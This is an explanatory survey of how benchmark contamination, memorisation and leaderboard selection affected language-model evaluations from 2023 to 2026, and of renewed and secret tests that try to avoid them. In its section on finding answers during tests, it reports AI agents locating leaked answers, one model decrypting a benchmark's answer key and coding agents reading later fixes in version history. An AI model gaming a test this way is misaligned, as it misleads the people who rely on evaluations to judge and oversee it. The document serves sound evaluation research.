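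Beger and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &. The digits only label colours, so the change leaves every task the same. In two runs on the 400 public evaluation tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 79% with digits and 65% with symbols. They suggest that the model had overfitted to the usual format through training on ARC tasks. Unfamiliar symbols could also be harder for a language model to read as a grid, and the experiment, which they call preliminary, does not separate the two explanations.

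There is also some evidence that the models form general categories of their own, rather than relying only on a collection of tricks. Mondorf and colleagues examined models' internal representations as the models processed the team's 1,600 puzzles, built around the ConceptARC concepts. The representations grouped the tasks by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring, removal or movement, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. They did not mainly group them by the intended concepts, such as "inside and outside", although an independent person labelling the tasks recognised the intended concept in 97% of cases.

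## How public language-model tests lost their value, 2023–2026

ARC's organisers could compare a program's score on the public puzzles with its score on hidden ones. Most well-known tests for language models had no hidden section, and their questions and answers were on the web. So from 2023, researchers looked for other ways to find out how much of a high score came from memorisation.

### A new copy of an old arithmetic test

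GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them for testing. By mid-2024 the best models got over 95% right. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style that people wrote without help from any language model.

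Comparing scores on old and new problems is misleading if the new ones are harder, as the rebuilt ImageNet had shown. The researchers therefore showed the writers three GSM8K problems and asked them for a new one that took a given number of steps. They then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

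The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. For a model scoring near 70%, chance would explain a difference of up to about 3.6 points between tests of this size. If memorisation alone explained a drop from 78% on the old test to 70% on the new one, the contamination formula implies that the model had memorised about 27% of the old test. Models from the Phi and Mistral families lost points at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, lost hardly any.

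This is good evidence that the leading models could solve such problems, but weak evidence that they had never seen the test. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, memorising a third of the questions adds only 1.7 points, which could be mistaken for chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had seen GSM8K and learned to solve the problems anyway. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test questions from the training data for that model alone.

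Even the models with a gap could solve problems they had not seen. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Memorisation of the test text explains only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their published training data included a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had collected similar problems for training, or had chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

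### The same problems with other numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used a method that needed fewer resources. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with variable names and numbers, and set conditions to keep each answer a whole number. It generated 50 versions of each template, making 50 tests of 100 problems.

Of 25 models, 21 did clearly better on the original problems than on a typical new set. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing only the names made little difference, while changing the numbers reduced accuracy more. Every model answered the same 100 original problems, so the 21 results are not independent. If those problems were slightly easier than the generated versions, most models' scores would drop together, although the researchers kept the numbers in a similar range to avoid this.

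Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much scores varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. A solver that slips at random on one problem in five would show an even larger gap, about 18 points, between its best and worst sets. The variation shows that the models were inconsistent, unlike a perfect reasoner, but careless errors can cause it as easily as memorisation can.

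In another experiment, the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. They concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. However, irrelevant information can mislead a model that has memorised nothing, so this result is better evidence about robustness than about contamination. Templates would also fail to detect a model that had memorised the method for each of the 100 problems, because the method stays the same.

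Later versions of the experiment changed more than the numbers. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) presents familiar Chinese puzzles with one condition subtly altered, so that the well-known answer is wrong. Leading models lost more than half of their performance in some cases, and neither extra instructions nor worked examples solved the problem. Some of these errors may come from treating the alteration as a user's typing mistake, which is sensible because it will often be one. For code, *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* rewrites programs without changing what they do. All ten models tested did significantly worse on the rewritten programs, and some changed places in the ranking, which had hardly happened with the rebuilt image tests. But the rewritten programs may also be harder to follow, so the drop does not directly measure memorisation.

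### Testing for the order of the questions

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to detect contamination without access to the training data. A benchmark file lists its questions in some order, which usually has no meaning. A model that has never processed the file should find that order about as probable as any other. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The procedure is as follows:

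1. Take the questions in their published order and divide them into consecutive groups, for example 50 groups of 20.
2. Compute the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each group in the published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each group many times and compute the average for the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first for every group.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero by more than chance would explain.

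The researchers tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, each included between one and 100 times. The procedure detected every set that appeared at least ten times, with results extremely unlikely to arise by chance, but none that appeared only once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies. Earlier work that they cite found that a single copy barely affects a model's score.

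They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a school science quiz unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, with a p-value of 0.001. With 38 comparisons, there would be about a 4% chance of at least one p-value that low even without contamination, so this evidence is borderline.

*MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same procedure to multilingual tests and did find contamination, in the instruction-tuned 7B versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. The difference may reflect the choice of tests. The finding could also be partly a false alarm, because the procedure is valid only if the order of the test items is arbitrary. One of the multilingual tests, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage, and keeping those questions together makes the text easier for any model to predict. However, the Gemma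 base model showed no preference for the original order, which counts against this explanation.

A positive result is strong evidence if the order really is arbitrary. A negative result rules out only repeated, word-for-word copies of the file. If the questions appear in the training data paraphrased, or one at a time on different web pages, the model never learns their order.

### Filters, canary strings and reworded questions

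Developers usually try to remove tests from the training data by looking for matching text. OpenAI looked for a shared run of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) examines how easily rewording a question can defeat this kind of matching. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", and Janet "consumes" three eggs where the original has "eats". The calculation is identical, but no run of ten words matches.

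Yang and colleagues had a language model reword whole tests until the filter found no overlap, and then trained small models on the result.

| Test | Model | Score before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval, 164 short programming problems | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

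Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU also raised the score on the English original, to 80.9%. In a separate check, a filter that looks for matching runs of ten words caught none of the reworded or translated questions. The experiment was deliberately extreme, since the MMLU models trained on the reworded test 16 times. A few such questions among trillions of words would have a much smaller effect.

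The researchers also built a better filter, which finds the training items most similar to each test question and uses GPT-4 to check whether any is the same problem. In samples of public training data, it found reworded versions of between 2% and 19% of the HumanEval problems. It found 12.8% of them in a set of exercises written by an OpenAI model, so a developer can contaminate a model by training it on another model's output. Some matches don't look like leaks, such as a HumanEval problem that asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n, which any large collection of beginners' code would include.

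It is also unclear when similarity between training and test problems becomes contamination. GSM8K has a training problem and a test problem about ages that differ only in the names and numbers. Yang and colleagues leave open whether such pairs count as contamination. If they do, the templates in *GSM-Symbolic* cannot detect it, because they also vary only the names and numbers.

Test-makers can help developers filter their training data by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in the test files. Developers can delete every document that contains the string, and a model that can complete it has probably trained on such a document. The method depends on developers' cooperation and protects only copies that still contain the string. Someone who discusses a question on a forum is unlikely to include the canary, and a paraphrase or translation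 leaves it out. A canary also does not help when the answers were public before the test existed.

### Asking models what they remember

SWE-bench, a coding test from 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each problem is based on a real issue, which is a report of a bug or a missing feature. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The original fix is public in the project's history. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test for new models.

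In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the project's name and the text of the issue, and asked which file needed changing. Without seeing the code, a model should often be unable to tell. The best models named a correct file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but for at most 53% of comparable problems from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas. The researchers also deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked the models to write them again. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the original for SWE-bench problems, compared with up to 18% for other tests.

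A model can name the correct file without remembering the problem. One issue in the test concerns an option of RidgeClassifierCV, a component of the scikit-learn library, and includes the line of code that imports the module containing it. Anyone familiar with scikit-learn could guess the file. Liang and colleagues therefore also report results that exclude issues mentioning a path or an import, and include recent issues from the same projects to separate memory of a problem from knowledge of a project. The comparison with other projects is stronger evidence, because those are also popular and were probably also in the training data. It is still imperfect, since a project like PyTorch has many more files to choose from.

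*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a stricter version. Experts reveal the issue to the model bit by bit, from general to specific, and check each reply for correct details they have not yet revealed. The model cannot get these details from the prompt, though it may guess some of them.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

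In 49 of these, the hidden tests require details that the description doesn't mention. In one, the task is to make a program read Python's type hints, but the tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26, the tests check for additional functions. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical routine, while the tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

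The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the test. If they were all impossible, even a perfect programmer would score only 83.6%, just above the record at the time. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, taken from the Django project, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. The model's chain of thought included the detail that this parameter had been added around version 4.1 of Django. Faulty grading therefore favours contaminated models, which can reproduce the original fix and pass tests that reject other correct solutions.

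OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some fixes or descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the exact change, including line numbers, when given little more than a problem's ID. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and a comment that the fix had deleted, but this is weaker evidence because those lines were in the old version of the project, which a model can read during the test.

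The post does not give the share of problems that each model remembered, so nobody can calculate how much contamination raised the scores. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the near-impossible problems from memory, those problems added 6.2 points to its score. Memory may also have helped with sound problems, where a remembered solution looks the same as one the model worked out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

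OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a harder test with 731 public tasks. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in this test, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this recommendation too. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

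| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter had selected |
| Tasks with serious faults | 82 | 200 according to AI agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers |
| Share of the whole test | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Signs of contamination | All three models recalled details of some tasks | Rarer, and no complete fix recalled |

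The faults behind the 30% figure are overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements or mislead, and tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. Contamination is not among them. The scores suggest that models still pass many of the broken tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones account for at most 72.6 points, so at least 7.7 of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Lax tests could explain 4.1 of those points. By the engineers' count, at least 14.4 points came from broken tasks, and lax tests could explain 9.4. Both counts leave about four or five points that could come from memory, lucky guesses or mistakes in the audit.

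### Finding the answers during the test

A model that can search the web can look up a test's answers without having memorised them. Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) examined the records of search agents on three question-and-answer tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the test, with its answers, on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share data. After the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. The effect on the total score is therefore less than half a point, but other websites can hold copies too, and more copies appear as people discuss a test.

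Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found leaked answers to 11 of the 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, a test of web research. It came across nine of them in published material. For the other two, it worked out that the question probably came from a benchmark, identified which one, and decrypted the answer key, whose password was also online. Such encryption keeps answers out of training data but doesn't stop an agent that can write and run code. The effect on the score was small because the 11 questions made up less than 1% of the test.

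Coding agents may be able to find answers without the web. In 2025, users of SWE-bench found that some agents had looked through the project's version history, which in some cases still contained the later fix. Organisers can remove such files, block websites and read the agents' records afterwards. In a test of web research, though, blocking websites also removes pages that an honest searcher would use.

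### How much of the progress was real

Contamination does not explain most of the progress on these tests. On GSM1k, the strongest models did about as well as on the original, and even the models with the largest gaps solved many problems that they could not have seen. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose by 57 points in eight months. The engineers judged 34.1% of its tasks to be broken, but even if models had gone from failing all of those to passing all of them, about 23 points of the rise would still have come from the other tasks. No model could recall a complete fix when OpenAI tested for it, so better programming explains those points more plausibly than memory does, although newer models may have seen more of the test.

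The case is weaker for comparisons between models. A gap of 8 points is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard, and contamination affected some model families much more than others. The case is also weaker near the top of a scale. Once the best models score 95% on GSM8K or 80% on SWE-bench Verified, many of the remaining failures may be faults in the test, and a model can gain the last few points by memorising the answers that the graders mark as correct.

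Similar scores on an old test and a fresh copy are also only limited evidence of generalisation. GSM1k's problems were written to be indistinguishable from GSM8K's, so a model trained on a million similar problems would do well on both. In Chollet's terms, the copy tests only local generalisation.

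## Tests that are renewed, 2024–2026

A fresh copy such as GSM1k gives an uncontaminated score only until its problems reach the web. To test one model after another, test-makers need a steady supply of new tasks. Some use problems with known release dates from contests that take place anyway. Others replace part of a test on a schedule, use a program to generate new versions of old questions, or ask questions that nobody can answer yet.

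### Contest problems with dates

LiveCodeBench takes its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. The paper by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) describes 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024. For each one, a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, about 17 on average. The researchers record the date of every contest so they can score a model separately on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If a developer has not published the cutoff, they use the model's release date.

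A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters had the largest drop, solving about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its training cutoff. Harder problems are unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended before the first of these contests, showed no comparable drop. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, so the contamination probably came mainly from LeetCode.

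Smaller drops are harder to interpret. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. The collection has about 39 problems a month, so roughly 350 in the earlier period and 160 in the later one. With samples of that size, chance alone could produce a gap of almost 9 points.

Dating the problems helps only as long as someone keeps adding new ones. According to *LiveCodeBench* (2026), by the independent testing company Vals AI, the newest version has over 1,000 problems dated between May 2023 and 2025. A model released in 2026 may have trained on all of them, which makes the collection much like an ordinary public test. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. In its last update, on 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6%, below the 86.6% of GPT-5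 Mini, a small model from the year before.

### New competitions, graded within days

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from human mathematics competitions, whose organisers already check that the problems are original. The researchers ran models within hours or at most a few days of each competition, before a developer could realistically train on the problems. They tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions in 2025, and marked any model released after a competition as possibly contaminated.

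They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the American high-school competition. To allow for differences in difficulty, they used human contestants' results, expecting a model to match about the same percentile of contestants in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than expected, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems developers are less likely to have included in their training data.

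Even new problems may closely resemble ones already online. A search found similar versions of eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and of one problem in HMMT 2025. Most of these problems were easy and hardly affected the results.

The published margins are too narrow for such a small number of problems. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% over four competitions with 130 problems, with a stated margin of ±2.4 points. Balunovic and colleagues had each model answer every problem four times and treated the 520 answers as independent. But a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again. If GPT-5 always succeeded or always failed on a given problem, the margin would be about twice as wide. The top three models were within one point of one another, so their order means little.

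Competitions that ask for proofs are harder for models. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the best model, GPT-5, scored 16 of 42 points, even though each model could choose the best of 32 attempts at each problem.

### Replacing a sixth of the questions each month

LiveBench covers more subjects, including mathematics, coding, reasoning, language and data analysis. Its questions come from recent competitions, research papers and datasets, along with harder versions of older tests, according to *LiveBench* (2024). Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The organisers replace about a sixth of the questions every month, so the whole test changes roughly every six months, according to *Position* (2026), a May 2026 paper that analyses 58 models' results on the test. The organisers also delay releasing the newest questions, according to the UK AI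 Security Institute's *LiveBench* page.

If the organisers always replace the oldest sixth first, the questions are between zero and five months old just after an update. If they had published each question immediately, a model whose training data ended four months before the update could have seen up to a third of them. Delaying publication reduces this risk, but the competitions and papers that the questions are based on may already be public. The paper's subtitle describes the test as "contamination-limited", which seems accurate.

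The organisers also make the questions harder over time, so a newer model can score lower than an older one did and still be better.

### Comparing scores across versions

One solution is to run the same reference models on both versions. Suppose that they average 60% on the old version and 50% on the new one, and that a new model scores 55% on the new version. Its score on the old scale can be estimated from odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

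1. The reference models' odds are 60/40 = 1.5 on the old version and 50/50 = 1 on the new one, so the old version multiplies the odds by 1.5.
2. The new model's odds on the new version are 55/45, or about 1.22.
3. On the old version they would be about 1.22 × 1.5 = 1.83, which corresponds to a score of 1.83/2.83, or about 65%.

Statisticians usually describe this as a shift in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The shift here is 0.41, which would raise a score of 95% to about 97%. Adding ten points would also give 65% in this example, but it would raise 95% to an impossible 105%.

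The method assumes that changing the version multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor. This assumption fails if the reference models have memorised part of the old version. Suppose they have memorised a sixth of it and their true accuracy is 52%. By the contamination formula, they would score 60%. The correct factor would then be 52/48, or 1.08, and the new model would get about 57% on the old scale. The method would instead give it 65% because the reference models' scores are inflated by contamination.

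The conversion also fails if the mix of subjects changes. If the new version has more geometry and the new model is unusually good at geometry, its converted score will be too high. If the reference models score close to 0% or 100% on either version, a few questions can change the odds enormously. Scores will eventually fall close to 0% if the questions keep getting harder and the reference models stay the same, so testers have to add stronger models. They may also lose access to old commercial models when the provider withdraws them.

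Gradual renewal offers another way to link scores over time. LiveBench keeps five-sixths of its questions from one month to the next, so models tested in different months could be compared on the shared questions alone. But these are also the questions a newer model is most likely to have seen. Errors also accumulate when monthly comparisons are chained together. If each comparison has an independent error of one point, a chain of six has an error of about √6, or 2.4 points.

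### Changing names and numbers

Generating new versions of a question with a program takes much less work than writing new questions by hand. For example, the question "Mia buys 6 boxes of 12 pens and loses 5 pens. How many does she have?" has the template "[Name] buys *a* boxes of *b* pens and loses *c*", with the answer *ab* − *c*. Setting *a* = 7, *b* = 9 and *c* = 4 changes the answer from 67 to 59.

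This detects a model that has memorised 67. It also tests whether the model can do the arithmetic with other numbers, and many models scored lower on GSM-Symbolic when the numbers changed. But a model that has memorised "multiply, then subtract the loss" for this story still gets every version right. Balunovic and colleagues reject such variants because the new versions need the same reasoning as the old. Like GSM1k, such variants test only local generalisation.

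Other methods change the wording, add context or have a language model write a related question. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 such methods, though not numerical templates, on five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose models that three detection methods had found to be uncontaminated.
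2. They rewrote each benchmark with each method that suited it.
3. They contaminated the models by training them on the original questions, either once along with 20,000 unrelated examples or three times with nothing else.
4. They compared the results question by question.

Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, in the original and rewritten versions. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after contamination. The following figures are for the multiple-choice test MMLU after the heavier contamination:

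| Method | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 85.2% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| Translation into Chinese | 76.1% | 85.5% |
| Six changes combined, including added context and new wrong options | 68.6% | 88.9% |
| New question in a similar style | 69.6% | 89.3% |
| New question about related facts | 65.5% | 96.5% |

Contamination changed the result on about 15% of the original questions, and using synonyms or translating the questions hardly reduced this share. No rewording made the questions significantly more resistant to contamination on all five benchmarks, though some worked well on a single benchmark. On RepliQA, which has questions about invented people and things, translation into Chinese raised resistance from 60% to 96%.

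Larger changes can also make the answer key wrong. One method expanded "At what age can you vote?" into a longer question about the United States, and the original answer no longer applied. Someone therefore has to check the rewritten questions, so the method saves much less work.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that low fidelity doesn't necessarily mean the new questions are poor. If a model answers 70% of both the old and the new questions correctly, and its success on an old question is independent of its success on the new one, the results agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. An entirely new test of the same difficulty could thus have lower fidelity than any method in the table. The results show that it is hard to decontaminate an old test while preserving it, but they are not evidence against writing a new one.

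### Questions about the future

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of 1,000 questions about future events, which a program generates and regularly updates. The answers cannot leak in advance because the outcomes are unknown when a system submits its forecasts. For comparison, the researchers also collected forecasts from experts and members of the public on 200 of the questions.

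A forecast is a probability, so a single outcome is weak evidence of its quality. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 70%, this is the best possible forecast, but it still scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 60% would average 0.22. Detecting such a small difference takes a great many questions, and the testers also have to wait for the events.

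*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, counts ForecastBench among the three main renewed forecasting tests but criticises some of its questions as irrelevant, such as those about professional chess players' ratings. Next month's rating is new information, but the type of question is familiar, and developers can practise on years of past ratings. ForecastBench also takes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, so a system might do well by copying the current odds if it can see them.

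### Unsolved problems in mathematics

An unsolved mathematical problem has no answer to leak either, and a solution would be new to everyone, including the developer. In this respect it comes closer than a forecast to Chollet's developer-aware generalisation. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or helped to popularise. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and apparent difficulty from 652 that were still open.

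Without an answer key, testers need another way to mark solutions. Some earlier tests used only problems whose solution is an object that a program can check, such as a graph. This rules out most of mathematics, and some of the objects may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in one of its own tests of this kind are unsolvable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) instead requires a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is also a valid task.

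In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. By the Wilson interval, its score is compatible with a success rate of about 1% to 10% on similar problems, and a score of zero is compatible with a rate of up to 5%. These ranges overlap, so Astra's lead could be due to chance. The two solutions were not lucky, because Astra solved both problems in every further attempt that Epoch AI made.

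The score depends heavily on the conditions. Astra solved three more problems in less systematic attempts with larger budgets, at $363 to $1,384 per solution. Requiring a Lean proof also makes the test harder, so a model might find the decisive idea and still get no credit. When an OpenAI model resolved another well-known Erdős problem, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

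By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had a published training cutoff later than June, so none should have been trained on the solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out problems solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

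Leaving out all 17 problems keeps the comparison fair but loses information. Astra's score falls from 2 of 68 to 0 of 51, the same as the other four models. No known attempt by AI has solved any of the remaining problems, so the test also tilts towards current models' weaknesses, much like tests built by adversarial selection.

### New questions every day in Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical method to convert the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the time. Most prompts are new, so memorised answers should be of little use, but developers can still tune their models to voters' preferences.

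*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result exploits luck, as do repeated submissions to any leaderboard. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 6 points, roughly what 3,000 votes give, the top-scoring version would appear about 12 points better than it was.

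LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the effect at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. LMArena adds that the effect shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive, and that a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that suggested a gain of more than 100 points used an arbitrary spread of scores. A model with an 11-point advantage wins just under 52% of the time, so LMArena has the better argument about luck alone, provided the published score includes enough votes cast after the selection.

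But the versions can also differ in substance, and a company may then select the one whose tone or formatting voters prefer. New votes won't remove that advantage. LMArena regards this selection as a way to find the best model, whereas Singh and colleagues see it as overfitting to the site. Which description fits depends on whether voters' preferences match what the score is supposed to measure.

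Companies may also learn from the prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In an experiment, training on more data from the site raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of people, so the gain on the site is unknown. It also says that any company may test privately and that it shows the best models more often for the users' benefit.

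Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. LMArena accepted part of the criticism. After the paper counted 205 models that had disappeared without notice, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

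### What renewal costs

Expert questions are expensive to write. Sun and colleagues cite a cost of over $120,000 for GPQA's 448 multiple-choice questions, or almost $270 each. At that price, replacing a sixth of the questions in a test of that size every month would cost about $240,000 a year for writing alone.

Checking answers also costs money. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page lists payments to mathematicians as the main expense of its test of open problems with checkable solutions, because both the problems and the programs that check them take a lot of work. Two of those problems were removed in July 2026 because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Grading by hand must be repeated for every new system. In the second round of First Proof, a test based on unpublished research results, thirty experts refereed 39 submissions from four AI systems.

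Testers must also rerun the reference models on every new version. Balunovic and colleagues spent only about $2,000 running all their models, but on FrontierMath Erdős a single attempt at each problem cost roughly $20,000 for GPT-6 Astra alone. Testers can save money by adding only a few questions at a time, but on a batch of 30, a model's score of 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

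MathArena and LiveCodeBench avoid most of the cost of writing problems by using ones that other people set for human contestants, but this also limits how hard the problems get. Balunovic and colleagues had already dropped the Kangaroo competition because it was too easy for models, and they expected competitions with numerical answers to saturate as early as 2026. Few annual competitions are hard enough to replace them.

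## Tests that are kept secret, 2024–2026

Test-makers could reuse their questions if they could keep them secret. But a model has to receive a question to answer it, so whoever operates the model can read the question too. A test's secrecy therefore depends on who runs the model and who else has a copy of the questions.

### Who can see what

| Arrangement | Who can read the tasks | Who has the model | Who has to be trustworthy |
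|---|---|---|---|
| Offline run | The organiser | The organiser receives a copy | The organiser |
| Call to the provider's API | The organiser and the provider | Only the provider | The provider |
| Run by a third party | The organiser and the third party | The provider and the third party | The third party |

Contestants in the ARC Prize competition submit a program to Kaggle, which runs it on the hidden tasks without internet access, so the program cannot call a commercial model or send the tasks to anyone. Under ARC Prize's rules for 2026, contestants must publish their code before they receive their official private scores. According to the previous year's competition page, *ARC Prize 2025*, the standings during the contest were based on the semi-private tasks and the final ranking on the private ones.

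ARC Prize tests leading commercial models through their APIs and relies on the providers' agreement not to retain the data. Its testing policy also prohibits providers from using the tests as a development tool. The policy requires commercial APIs to earn more than $10 million a month, because ARC Prize expects a large business to face pressure to build models that work well in general. Customers may well abandon a model that is only good at tests, but a company can build a generally useful model and also prepare for a test whose results it plans to advertise.

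*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft Research India, describes the third arrangement, in which an outside body receives both the model and the tasks, runs the test and reports the score. This keeps the tasks hidden from the provider and the model hidden from the organiser, but the provider has to let the model, its most valuable property, leave its own computers. Kaggle already runs the ARC competition in a similar way, though contestants there have less to lose because they must publish their code anyway.

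### The path of one semi-private task

When ARC Prize tests a commercial model, a single grid puzzle travels roughly as follows:

1. ARC Prize's testing program reads the demonstrations and the test input from a hidden file. The solution stays with ARC Prize.
2. The program sends the puzzle to the provider's API. From here on, its secrecy depends on the provider and on any company whose servers the provider rents.
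3. The model works on the puzzle. Copies could remain in request logs, in records for detecting misuse or in reports of technical faults. The agreement forbids the provider to keep them.
4. A model with web search might include part of the puzzle in a query to another company. ARC Prize leaves web search off for this reason.
5. The answer comes back, and ARC Prize marks it. The provider doesn't receive the answer key, but its staff could probably solve the puzzle themselves if they had kept it.
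6. ARC Prize repeats the process for other levels of reasoning effort, other models and other providers.

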